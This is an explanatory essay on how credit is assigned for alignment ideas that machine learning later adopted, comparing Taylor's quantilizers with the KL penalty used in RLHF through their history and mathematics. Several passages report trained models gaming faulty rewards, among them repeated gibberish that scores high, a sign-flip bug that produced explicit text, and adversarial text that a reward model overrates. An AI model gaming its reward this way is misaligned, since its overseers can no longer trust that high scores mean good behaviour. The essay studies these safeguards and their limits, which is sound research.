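# Independent rediscovery and credit for alignment ideas adopted in machine learning

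## What it means to credit an idea that was found more than once

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people want. In much of the early work, researchers produced mathematical models of agents, often with no system to test them on. Over the same years, the far larger field of machine learning, which builds systems by fitting them to data, was developing its own methods. Several methods now standard in machine learning look much like older alignment proposals. Sometimes machine learning researchers took the idea from alignment research, sometimes two groups independently solved the same problem in the same way, and sometimes nobody noticed the resemblance until years later.

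One pair of ideas shows why credit can be hard to assign. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, proposed an agent called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, explains that an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action will find strange actions if the score leaves something out. For example, an agent told to make money on the stock market may crash the market in the process. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the best fraction q, so with q = 0.1 it picks from the best tenth. No action can then become more than ten times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. Taylor showed that the expected harm from relying on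 the agent is therefore at most ten times the expected harm from relying on the trusted distribution.

Four years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI did something that sounds similar. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), they trained a version of the language model GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or vivid style and to summarize articles. Training raised the score that a second model, fitted to human judgments, gave to the text. Without a limit, this kind of training produces incoherent text that scores well, so the team subtracted a penalty that grew as the new model moved away from the original one. Like Taylor's proposal, this method starts with a trusted distribution and improves on it without moving too far away. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that most implementations use the penalty,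 although many developers of reasoning models, which work through long chains of steps before answering, have dropped it.

Ziegler and colleagues write that their penalty follows two papers by Natasha Jaques and colleagues, from 2017 and 2019, on music and dialogue. People on alignment forums have since described the penalty as quantilization that the field reached by accident. If they are right, Taylor published first, but that may have made no difference to what anyone built. Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI team, was an alignment researcher, so it isn't safe to assume the team were outsiders to alignment. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends the work of those years on alignment grounds.

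### The terms

An alignment formalism is a mathematical definition or model meant to make precise how an AI system can be made to do what people want. It need not come with a method for building anything. *Quantilization*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, calls one such formalism, the quantilizer, more a theoretical tool than a practical design. A training technique, by contrast, is a procedure that engineers can run, and it may come with no claim about safety. Much of the trouble in comparing the two fields comes from asking whether a definition and a procedure are "the same idea".

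A policy is the rule or probability distribution by which a system chooses its actions or outputs. "Turn the heater on below 70°F" is a policy for a thermostat. A language model's policy is the probability of each possible response to a given prompt. A reward is a number that measures how good an action or output is, and reinforcement learning is training that changes a policy so that it collects more reward. A thermostat's reward is easy to write down, for example as one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, but nobody can write such a formula for a good summary. Developers therefore use a reward model, a learned function that predicts how highly people would rate a behavior or text. Ziegler and colleagues showed raters four continuations of a passage, asked them to pick the best, and fitted the reward model to their choices. Training a policy against such a reward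 model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

The reference policy is the trusted or original policy that developers keep the trained one close to. They measure closeness with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a trained policy π and a reference policy ρ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \rho) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}$$

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. In words: take the outputs that the trained policy produces, ask how many times likelier training has made each one, take the logarithm, and average.

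Suppose a model can give only two answers, A and B, and the reference policy gives each half the time. After training, the model gives A 90% of the time and B 10%. The KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Swapping the two policies in the formula gives 0.511, so the KL divergence is not strictly a distance, though practitioners often call it one.

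A KL penalty is a term subtracted from the reward in proportion to this divergence. Training then aims for the highest value of

$$\text{expected reward} \;-\; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \rho)$$

and the developers choose β. Let answer A earn a reward of 1 and answer B nothing, and set β to 1. The untrained policy scores 0.5. The 90/10 policy scores 0.9 − 0.368 = 0.532. A policy that always answers A has a divergence of ln 2, about 0.693, and scores only 0.307, so the policy that would win on reward alone comes last. Lower β to 0.1 and the order changes: always answering A scores 0.931 and the 90/10 policy 0.863. Real language models have far more than two outputs and move much further. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β to reach 6 nats for vivid writing and 10 nats for cheerful writing. At 10 nats, a typical continuation is about 22,000 times as likely under the trained model as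 under the original.

### How a later technique can be related to an earlier formalism

A hypothetical paper from 2012 defines a "hesitant agent" as one that asks a person for help whenever its scores for the two best actions differ by less than some threshold. Ten years later, software that does this is widespread. What might have happened in between?

Earlier work has causal influence on later work when it is among the later work's causes, whether through reading, people, code or funding. For example, a student of a paper's author might have taken a job at a firm that makes warehouse robots and built a rule from the paper into the control code. The firm's engineers may never have opened the paper, and their publications may not mention it.

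Or perhaps a team writing hospital software kept getting complaints about confident wrong suggestions, so they added a prompt that appears when two diagnoses score nearly the same. The rule they wrote for showing it was the same inequality as in the 2012 paper, which no one on the team had read or heard of. This is independent rediscovery, in which later work reaches the same content without influence from the earlier work.

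Retrospective relabeling is a different case, in which someone describes an existing technique as an instance of a formalism that played no part in producing it. Suppose an essayist notices that email programs have long put doubtful messages in an "unsure" folder, and announces that spam filters were hesitant agents all along. The description may be illuminating, or even exact, but it isn't evidence of where spam filters came from.

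These relations can overlap. A technique that engineers rediscovered independently can also attract a new label later, as the hospital software might if the essayist heard of it. It then matters how well the label fits. Independent rediscovery requires the content to match, but people often apply labels based on a loose likeness, which is easy to find between any two attempts to restrain an optimizer. Influence also comes in degrees. A half-remembered talk and a line-by-line implementation both count as causes, but they do not deserve the same weight.

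Two works can also resemble each other because both draw on older ideas. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces RLHF to several fields that were once far apart. Its optimization methods come from control theory, the engineering of systems such as aircraft and power plants, and the word "reward" comes from the psychology of animal learning. The idea that a decision should weigh each good or evil by its probability goes back at least to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662. The expected utility by which a quantilizer ranks its actions belongs to that same tradition. A quantilizer and a language model under a KL penalty are therefore loosely related, since both start with an agent that maximizes an expected quantity and limit how far it does so. When common ancestry explains a resemblance this well, the resemblance is weak evidence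 that one side borrowed from the other.

Influence can also run from machine learning into alignment. Lambert's history of reward models begins with work such as TAMER, in which people scored an agent's actions and the system learned a reward model from the scores. This was a tool for getting reinforcement learning to work, and researchers only later proposed reward models as a way to study alignment. Lambert and colleagues in turn trace the use of RLHF on language models to a 2018 paper by Jan Leike and colleagues on whether learned reward models could make value alignment scale. Reward modeling therefore looks like an alignment idea that machine learning adopted if the history starts in 2018, but the reverse if it starts with TAMER.

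### Stating an idea, showing that it works, getting it used

Asking "Who invented it?" usually lumps together contributions that different people made at different times. Taylor stated an idea and proved results about it. Ziegler and colleagues contributed a demonstration, in which they tuned a model with 5,000 human comparisons and raters preferred its vivid continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. Their results were mixed, since the summarizing models learned largely to copy, lifting whole sentences 71% of the time on one dataset and 98% on the other. The team suspected that raters had rewarded copying because it was quick to check. Adoption came later, and RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022 and said it had trained with the method.

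Having an idea, testing it convincingly, and putting it to use can each be the hard part. An idea may be obvious to everyone in a field for years before someone spends the money on a convincing test, and that test may then go unused until a product depends on it. A person can deserve nearly all the credit for one stage and none for the next.

Arguments about RLHF go wrong when the parties have different stages in mind. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one participant argued that ChatGPT need not have arrived when it did, because Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused laboratory that had set up its own RLHF pipeline. Another replied that RLHF was a real but modest improvement over supervised training (imitation of good examples), and that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. The first participant was discussing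 who was ready to adopt the method, while the second was discussing whether it made the product succeed. Both could be right, in which case the people who developed RLHF would keep the credit for a working technique, but much of the credit for ChatGPT would go elsewhere.

### Five questions for any case

Whether two ideas are the same has to be judged by their mathematics, because a phrase like "stay close to a trusted distribution" could describe many different methods. A quantilizer limits how much the probability of any single action can rise, while a KL penalty penalizes an average over outputs. If a guarantee holds for a formalism but not for a technique that resembles it, the technique's developers did not rediscover the guarantee.

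A citation to earlier work, such as the one to Jaques and colleagues, is good evidence of how an idea reached its later developers. A missing citation is much weaker evidence that they didn't know the work. Lambert and colleagues point out that writing on RLHF hardly mentions inverse reinforcement learning, an established subfield that infers a reward function from an agent's behavior and is closely related to reward modeling. They attribute this to the engineering path by which RLHF developed, so even well-known, closely related work can go uncited.

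Credit may also depend on what the developers said they were trying to do. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the model's outputs varied, to keep the policy in the range where the reward model is valid, and, in the style tasks, to keep the text coherent and on topic. None of these purposes concerns a powerful agent with a flawed goal, though the worry about the reward model's range is close to Taylor's worry about scores that leave things out. The same paper also presents reward learning for language as a key to making reinforcement learning "practical and safe", so the work is hard to classify as only engineering or only safety. Even a safety motive does not settle the question, since Christiano, who had one, rejects treating progress on RLHF as progress on alignment.

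Ziegler and colleagues name a concurrent paper by Florian Böhm and colleagues, who also learned a reward function for summaries from human evaluations and optimized it with reinforcement learning. Such simultaneous discovery is common in science and does not make either team's work less original, but it does suggest that the field would soon have had the method even without one of them.

The hardest question is what came sooner, or turned out differently, because of the contribution. Credit measured this way is counterfactual credit, and a researcher can have priority without any of it. Suppose that none of the work leading from Jaques and colleagues to Ziegler and colleagues drew on the quantilizer. Then the KL penalty would have arrived at the same time and in the same form without Taylor's paper. Taylor would still have been the first to state and prove the paper's results, but would have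 no counterfactual credit for the penalty.

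## The KL penalty: from control theory to language models

Almost every step toward the KL penalty was published in a paper with a reference list, so it is possible to check whether the quantilizer influenced it. The penalty can be traced from OpenAI's language models back to a music project at Google, and from there to control theory in the 2000s. The formula stayed nearly the same, but the reasons for using it changed.

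### The formula and its solution

Ziegler and colleagues applied the penalty to each piece of text separately. Their training algorithm maximized a modified reward:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

Here x is the prompt, such as an article to summarize, y is the model's reply, and r(x,y) is the reward model's score. The model in training writes that reply with probability π(y|x) and the original model with probability ρ(y|x), and β sets how much the difference between them changes the score. If training has made a reply ten times as likely, the reply loses β × ln 10, about 2.3β, from its score. A reply that has become less likely gets a bonus. Averaged over the replies the model in training produces, the deduction is β times the KL divergence, so this is the KL-penalized objective of the previous section in a form that can be computed one sample at a time.

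The best policy has an exact formula. Fix a prompt, drop x from the notation, and define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where Z is just the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/ρ(y)) + β ln Z. Put that into the objective, and the terms in ln ρ cancel:

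$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\rho) = \beta \ln Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest at π = π\*. This best policy is the original model with each reply's probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and then rescaled. In the earlier example with two equally likely answers, a reward of 1 for A and β = 1, the best policy gives A 73.1% of the time. It scores 0.620, compared with 0.532 for the 90/10 policy.

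An example with a faulty reward model is more instructive. Say the original model answers a request with a dull summary 60% of the time, a good one 39% of the time and a string of nonsense 1% of the time. The reward model scores these 0, 1 and 3, so it wrongly ranks the nonsense first. The formula then gives these policies:

| | Dull (score 0) | Good (score 1) | Nonsense (score 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
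| Original model | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| β = 2 | 46.6% | 49.9% | 3.5% |
| β = 1 | 32.2% | 57.0% | 10.8% |
| β = 0.5 | 8.0% | 38.3% | 53.7% |
| No penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At β = 1, the policy benefits from the useful part of the reward model, and the error does moderate harm. At β = 0.5, the harm from the error outweighs the benefit. A reply that the original model would never give has zero probability at any β, because the formula multiplies by ρ.

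### KL control

Todorov's 2007 paper *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* used a KL cost to make planning problems easier to compute. In such a problem, a walker might take random steps on a map until reaching a goal. Each location has a cost, and a controller can change the odds of each step, also at a cost. Todorov set the cost of changing the odds equal to the KL divergence between the controlled odds and the original ones.

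Planning problems of this type normally require solving the Bellman equation, which defines the value of every state by a search for the best action there. With Todorov's cost the search disappears. The best odds of stepping from state i to state j are the uncontrolled odds p(i,j) multiplied by e^(−v(j)), where v(j) is the expected future cost from j, and then rescaled. Substituting this solution and writing z for e^(−v) leaves

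$$z(i) = e^{-q(i)} \sum_j p(i,j)\, z(j)$$

where q(i) is the cost of being in state i. This is a set of linear equations, which computers solve quickly.

Todorov used the random walk as a default against which to measure effort, not as behavior to preserve. The KL cost was sometimes a nuisance. To find shortest paths on a grid, Todorov raised the other costs until the KL cost had little effect.

Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, analyzed the same class of problems using whole trajectories instead of single steps. The total cost is the KL divergence from the uncontrolled trajectories plus the expected cost of the states visited. The best distribution over trajectories is the uncontrolled one multiplied by e^(−cost) and rescaled. With reward as negative cost and β = 1, this is the formula for π\*.

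Kappen and colleagues wanted the formula because it turns control into probabilistic inference, for which many approximate methods exist. One of their two test problems was moving blocks into a single stack. An exact method needed about 15 gigabytes of memory for 4 blocks and 6 positions, while an approximate one could handle 40 blocks and 8 positions.

Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2010), in *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control*, presented an iterative method for general control problems. Each round finds the best policy under a KL penalty for departing from the current policy, then uses the result as the current policy for the next round. They proved that the expected cost never rises from one round to the next. They also reported that Kappen's group had been working "independently and in parallel" on an algorithm with significant overlap, although the motivation and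 derivation differed. Independent rediscovery had therefore already occurred within control theory years before anyone applied these equations to language models.

### Melodies, molecules and chat

Natasha Jaques interned in the summer of 2016 at Magenta, Google's project on machine-generated music. Magenta's *Tuning recurrent networks with reinforcement learning* (2016) describes the work's aim as teaching a melody-writing network some rules of music theory while letting it keep what it had learned from real songs. Before this training, about 63% of the network's notes were in passages that repeated one note excessively.

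In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017) wrote their objective as the expected reward divided by a constant c, minus the KL divergence from the original network. Multiplying this objective by c gives the KL-penalized objective with β = c. They name Todorov, Kappen and Rawlik as sources of KL control and adapted one of their own algorithms from Rawlik's.

Jaques and colleagues mainly changed the reference policy. Rawlik's algorithm used the policy from the previous round, and another algorithm they drew on used a uniform distribution, in which every action is equally likely. They instead used a frozen copy of a network trained on data, so the reference was now worth preserving.

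Their reason was that hand-written rewards often "cannot be fully trusted", a concern familiar to anyone worried about misspecified goals. Their music rules came from a composition textbook and were admittedly incomplete. Training cut the share of notes in repetitive passages to 0.03% or less, and listeners rated the new melodies as significantly more pleasing. The team also trained a network on the rules alone, and it lost everything it had learned from the songs. Its notes had an average probability of about 0.026 under the original network, the same as picking at random from the 38 available actions.

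The same paper's second experiment, on drug-like molecules written as strings of letters, was less successful. The share of valid molecules rose only from 30.3% to 35.8%, and a measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417, because the trained model favored simple molecules full of carbon. The model could also score well by writing the one-letter molecule "N" repeatedly or by writing long chains of carbon atoms. The KL penalty was evidently not enough to prevent this, so the team added penalties for both to the reward by hand.

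The penalty served a different purpose in the dialogue work. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) wanted to train a chatbot only on a fixed record of 14,232 exchanges between people and chatbots, so that they could test it before it talked to the public. The standard method, Q-learning, estimates the future reward of every possible next word and favors the word with the highest estimate. With 20,000 words to choose from, some estimates are far too high by chance, especially for words that are rare in the record. A system that could try those words out would soon correct the errors, but one trained only on a fixed record can't. A KL penalty keeps the chatbot close to a pretrained language model, and so mostly to words for which there is data.

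In this experiment, the chatbot earned rewards for signs that users were enjoying themselves, such as positive sentiment, laughter and long conversations, and for asking questions. Without the penalty, it asked a question in every turn and filled each turn to the maximum length with near-nonsense. People rated the chatbots on five seven-point scales, and the average total was 11.9 for the basic version without the penalty and between 14.0 and 14.7 for the three versions with it. None of these versions received higher quality ratings than the pretrained model they started from, which Jaques and colleagues attributed to rewards that only partly captured what makes a good conversation.

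Their paper also cites 2017 work by Paul Christiano and colleagues on learning from human comparisons, as an example of explicit feedback that would not scale. The borrowing at OpenAI, later in the year their paper appeared, was therefore between groups already linked by citation.

### OpenAI's test without the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues, who say they follow both Jaques papers, showed what the penalty did by training a language model without it. They first trained a classifier on Amazon reviews to judge whether text was positive, then used its score in place of human ratings. The language model trained on that score reached an average of about +8.0, which corresponds to the classifier assigning a 99.97% probability that the text was positive. The text was gibberish, and all six printed samples, from three different story openings, are the same string of words, ending in "easily easily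 easily!"

They tried again with an entropy bonus, an extra reward for varied output, and the model produced more varied gibberish. This happened because an entropy bonus is the same, up to a constant, as a KL penalty whose reference policy gives every string of words equal probability. The bonus therefore pulls the model toward random words and lacks the real penalty's pull toward English.

Splitting the penalty in two makes its purposes easier to see:

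$$-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)} = -\beta\ln\pi(y\mid x) + \beta\ln\rho(y\mid x)$$

The π term is an entropy bonus, which serves the first of the team's three purposes, keeping the output varied. The ρ term rewards text that the original model would plausibly have written, which serves the other two, keeping the reward model valid and the text coherent. In the style tasks, coherence had to come from the penalty because the team asked raters to judge only style.

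A coding error reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Reversing the reward alone would normally produce incoherent text, but with the penalty reversed too, the model kept writing natural language while aiming for the lowest ratings. Raters had been told to give low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The team was asleep and found out only when training had finished. The penalty had kept the text fluent without affecting whether it was any good.

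The team knew the exact solution π\* and compared their models with it. They estimated the best reward possible at each level of KL divergence by drawing many samples from the original model and reweighting them by e^(r/β). After two million training samples, their models still fell well short of that reward. Their references don't include Todorov, Kappen or Rawlik, so a reader has to go through Jaques's papers to find where the mathematics came from.

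### A second use of KL limits

Reinforcement learning researchers also use KL divergence to keep training stable. In trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2015, each update must stay close to the policy just before it. Data collected with the old policy is a poor guide to a very different new one, so large updates are risky. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from 2017, has the same aim. In the music paper, Jaques and colleagues contrast such updates with their own method, which keeps the policy close to a frozen reference.

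Limiting how far the policy moves in each round does not limit how far it moves in total. Suppose each round finds the exact optimum for a penalty β, and the result becomes the reference for the next round. After n rounds the policy is proportional to ρ(y)e^(nr(y)/β), the same as after a single round with penalty β/n. In the example with the three summaries, one round at β = 2 raises the probability of the nonsense summary from 1% to 3.5%, and four rounds at the same penalty raise it to 53.7%.

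Ziegler and colleagues used both kinds of limit together: PPO limited each update, and the penalty limited the total distance from the original model. The idea of adjusting β automatically may also have come partly from PPO. Their controller changed β by at most 2% at a time to keep the divergence near a target. Lambert points out in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture that accompanies the textbook, that an early version of PPO had already doubled or halved β for the same purpose.

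### The Bayesian reading

By 2022 the penalty was standard, but Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) wrote in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that its motivation was "not widely understood". They argue that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, the policy with the highest expected reward would produce the single best text every time. Most users of a language model want a range of good texts, so on this view maximizing expected reward is the wrong objective.

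Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a distribution representing one's initial beliefs, and updates it on evidence to get a posterior. Korbak and colleagues treat the original model ρ as the prior and e^(r/β) as the evidence, which makes π\* the posterior. Training with the penalty then means searching for the policy closest to π\*. This follows from the equation derived earlier, since maximizing the objective means minimizing the KL divergence from π\*.

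They also argue that the method succeeds because of the penalty, not because it maximizes reward. Their evidence is that reward maximization degenerates without a penalty, while some methods that minimize a different divergence, and don't use reinforcement learning, work about as well as the penalized method. This is persuasive about fluency and variety but weaker as a case against the importance of the reward, because the alternative methods also need a target distribution that encodes what people want.

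Korbak and colleagues relabeled the penalty in retrospect, since Ziegler and colleagues had chosen it three years earlier for other reasons. Unusually for such relabeling, the new interpretation fits exactly and comes from the research that led to the technique. Korbak and colleagues say that their view stems from "control as inference", for which they cite Levine's *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018). Kappen and colleagues had published the same equivalence for KL control in 2009, and Jaques had built on that work. Engineers had kept using the formula but lost sight of its inferential meaning, which Korbak and colleagues restored.

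The Bayesian reading has added less to practice. Korbak and colleagues concede that it gives little guidance on settings such as β. It also does not explain another team's experimental finding that reward during training grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence.

### Where the penalty stands now

Lambert writes in the textbook that KL control quickly became a core technique for fine-tuning pretrained models. The lecture, which covers work up to the middle of 2026, describes developers relying on it less. Those who still use the penalty mostly set a small fixed β. Some reasoning recipes drop it. In these, a program checks whether an answer is right, for example by comparing it with a known solution, which is much harder to exploit than a learned reward model.

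The trend has continued with models trained to use tools over many steps. Lambert reports that GLM-5's developers removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. When training TMax, an agent that uses a terminal, Lambert's own team found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe sets β to zero.

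Developers of such agents worry more about a gap between the policy that generates the training data and the policy that the data updates. The two can drift apart over long tasks, partly because they run on different software. Newer methods therefore exclude data on which the two differ too much. This practice descends from the kind of limit used in TRPO, so these methods still include a safeguard for stability, though they no longer try to keep the model close to the original.

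Some of that closeness may arise without a penalty. Lambert cites research by Shenfeld and colleagues which found that, when several policies solve a new task, reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs tends to settle on ones near the original. The solution π\* is also the starting point of direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model.

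### Who gets the credit

Judging by the mathematics, Jaques and Ziegler almost certainly used the same technique. Ziegler and colleagues kept Jaques's 2017 objective and its frozen reference model, and replaced the hand-written rules with a reward model. KL control uses the same equations, though the reference had no special value in Todorov's work, so control theory supplied the formula but not the idea of preserving a trained model.

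OpenAI's team cites Jaques, and Jaques cites the control theorists. Jaques has also discussed this influence on the podcast TalkRL. Neither the music paper nor the paper by Ziegler and colleagues cites Taylor. People on the OpenAI team may well have heard of quantilizers, but the papers they cite already contained everything they needed. Later histories are less exact. For example, Lambert's lecture credits the 2017 paper with applying the penalty to dialogue, but that paper was about melodies and molecules, and the dialogue work came two years later.

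Motives at OpenAI were mixed. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, apparently Christiano, recalls choosing language models as the most important domain for studying alignment. So researchers with alignment goals borrowed a tool that machine learning researchers had developed for melodies and chatbots. On this evidence, the penalty would have been adopted without Taylor's work.

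Jaques and colleagues deserve some credit, but it's hard to say how much. Anyone who trained a language model on a learned reward with no restraint would have seen it produce gibberish almost at once, and both the control theory and the KL version of PPO suggested a remedy. The overlap between Rawlik's algorithm and the one from Kappen's group also suggests that people working with these equations tend to arrive at similar methods. But the formula had been available since 2007, and by 2016 several teams had used reinforcement learning to improve pretrained text models and, according to Jaques and colleagues, had let the new training overwrite what the models had learned. The remedy was therefore not obvious to everyone who could have used it. By 2019, though, models were much stronger and there was more to preserve, so a long delay in finding the remedy seems unlikely.

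## Quantilizers and the KL penalty compared

Researchers did not need Taylor's work on quantilizers to arrive at the KL penalty, but they may still have independently rediscovered the same idea. Comparing what each method guarantees would settle this.

### Taylor's guarantee

Call the reference policy ρ. Under a quantilizer, every action in the best fraction q of ρ has probability ρ(a)/q, and every lower-scoring action has probability zero. (An action that straddles the cutoff gets whatever probability is left over.) So for every action a, the quantilizer's probability Q(a) satisfies

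$$Q(a) \le \frac{\rho(a)}{q}$$

Now let c(a) be any cost that the score leaves out, as long as it is never negative. Multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all actions:

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \rho(a)\,c(a)$$

That is the whole proof. It works without any knowledge of what the cost is or which actions carry it.

The converse also holds. Suppose a policy makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as ρ does. If only that action has a cost, the policy's expected cost is more than 1/q times the reference policy's. A policy is therefore guaranteed to keep its expected cost within 1/q times the reference policy's, for every possible cost, only if it keeps each action's probability within 1/q times its probability under ρ. Taylor's optimality theorem follows from this. No policy with the guarantee has a higher expected score than the quantilizer, because the quantilizer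 gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, used the theorem to derive a lower bound on performance. If the reference policy's expected unmeasured harm is at most k, the quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected score minus k/q. Suppose a human trader earns $100 a day on average and does $10 of harm that the accounts leave out, for a true value of $90. A 0.1-quantilizer that earns $300 does at most $100 of harm on average, so its true value is at least $200. A 0.01-quantilizer might earn $400, but its average harm could reach $1,000. The theorem doesn't determine q, so someone has to weigh the higher score from a smaller q against the weaker bound.

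### Where the guarantee fails

The cost must never be negative, so the score may overrate an action but not underrate it. Carey studied what happens when the cost can be negative. If there is a limit to how bad hidden effects can be but not to how good, the best guarantee comes from either plain maximization or plain imitation, never from anything in between. If there is no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee.

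MIRI had already listed a related weakness, that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. If half of the trader's ordinary actions hide a benefit of a million dollars and the other half hide a harm of the same size, the trader breaks even on average. A quantilizer could happen to draw only from the harmful half. Its expected cost would be just twice the trader's, well within the bound, but it would lose the benefits that offset the trader's harms.

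MIRI also lists repeated decisions as a problem. An agent that applies a 0.1-quantilizer separately to each of six decisions can make a particular sequence a million times as likely as it was under the base distribution. To keep that factor to at most ten, the agent has to rank whole sequences, which is much harder to compute. This problem is common for language models, because a reply is a sequence of hundreds of word choices.

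Carey also ran experiments on three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty scores. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, although the true goal was to travel. In another, a pinball player could score highly by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks that imitated only the best-scoring fraction of human demonstrations. In all three tasks they beat agents trained to maximize the faulty score. Compared with plain imitation, only the robot with q = 0.01 did substantially better, and in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse. The theorem's guarantee applied only to pinball, so it was a poor guide to where the method would work.

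### One disaster in a million

The KL penalty, by contrast, works on an average. Take a reference policy with a one-in-a-million chance of a disastrous action. A 0.01-quantilizer takes that action at most once in 10,000 times, even if the faulty score ranks it first. Now take a policy that chooses the disaster 10% of the time and otherwise behaves exactly like the reference policy. Its KL divergence is

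$$0.1\,\ln\frac{0.1}{0.000001} + 0.9\,\ln\frac{0.9}{0.999999} \approx 1.151 - 0.095 \approx 1.06 \text{ nats}$$

The quantilizer's KL divergence from the reference policy is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, so the policy with a 10% chance of disaster is much closer to the reference policy than the quantilizer is. Ziegler and colleagues allowed divergences of 6 and 10 nats. A policy could take the disastrous action 48% of the time at 6 nats and 76% of the time at 10.

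In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) cite Jaques and Ziegler for KL regularization and, in the same paragraph, Taylor and Carey for quantilization, which they call "closely related". They also write that a KL constraint keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they were unlikely under the reference policy. The example shows that this depends heavily on the size of the constraint. To keep the probability of the disaster to one in 10,000 by KL alone, a developer would have to set the limit at about 0.00036 nats, which would allow hardly any training.

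This comparison is a little unfair to the penalty, since training with a penalty doesn't pick the worst policy within some distance. It aims for the optimum π\*, which multiplies each probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. If every reward lies between r_min and r_max, the rescaling constant Z is at least e^(r_min/β), and so

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\rho(y)} \le e^{(r_{\max}-r_{\min})/\beta}$$

A bounded reward therefore gives the penalized optimum the same kind of guarantee as Taylor's, with this cap in place of 1/q. For rewards between 0 and 1, setting β to 0.217 gives a cap of 100, the same as a 0.01-quantilizer's. But the cap grows exponentially as β falls, reaching about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 485 million at β = 0.05.

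The cap also applies only to the exact optimum at a fixed β, whereas Ziegler and colleagues kept adjusting β and their models stopped well short of the optimum. Like the quantilizer's cap, it becomes looser as sequences get longer. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) gives a version of the cap for a method that adjusts a model's choices one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. With scores between 0 and B and replies of at most T tokens, the logarithm of the ratio is at most TB/β. For a reply of 100 tokens with B and β both 1, that permits a ratio of about 10^43.

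### Unbounded rewards and a stricter divergence

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied the case without a bound in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They treat the reward as true value plus an error, and the result depends on whether the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. If it is, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

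Suppose that under the reference policy, the chance of a reward above t is 1/t². Rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a million times and average 2,000. A policy that produces them 1% of the time gains about 20 in average reward, with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats from the reference policy. Rewards above a million occur once in a trillion times and average two million, so a policy that produces them once in 100,000 times also gains about 20, but with a divergence of only 0.00015 nats. Higher thresholds give the same gain with even less divergence. Such a policy behaves like the reference policy nearly all the time, and its extra reward comes from rare, enormous errors in the reward, so its true value need not improve at all.

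If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true value, weakening the penalty raises true value without limit, provided true value has no upper bound. Kwa and colleagues doubt that independence holds in practice. They also point out that training may not find the bad policies, even though such policies exist.

A quantilizer does no better than a KL penalty when reward errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues also analyzed an agent that samples at random from everything above a reward threshold, which is a quantilizer whose q shrinks as the threshold rises. Under slightly stronger assumptions, heavy-tailed errors again push its true value back to the reference policy's level. This is consistent with Taylor's theorem, which limits harm but leaves open whether the agent does any good.

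Kwa and colleagues tested how heavy the tails are in real reward models by scoring tens of thousands of token sequences with two open models. The results looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They then searched for adversarial text that one of the models would overrate. Producing the best example 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. So the danger is probably absent in models like these, though both are small by current standards.

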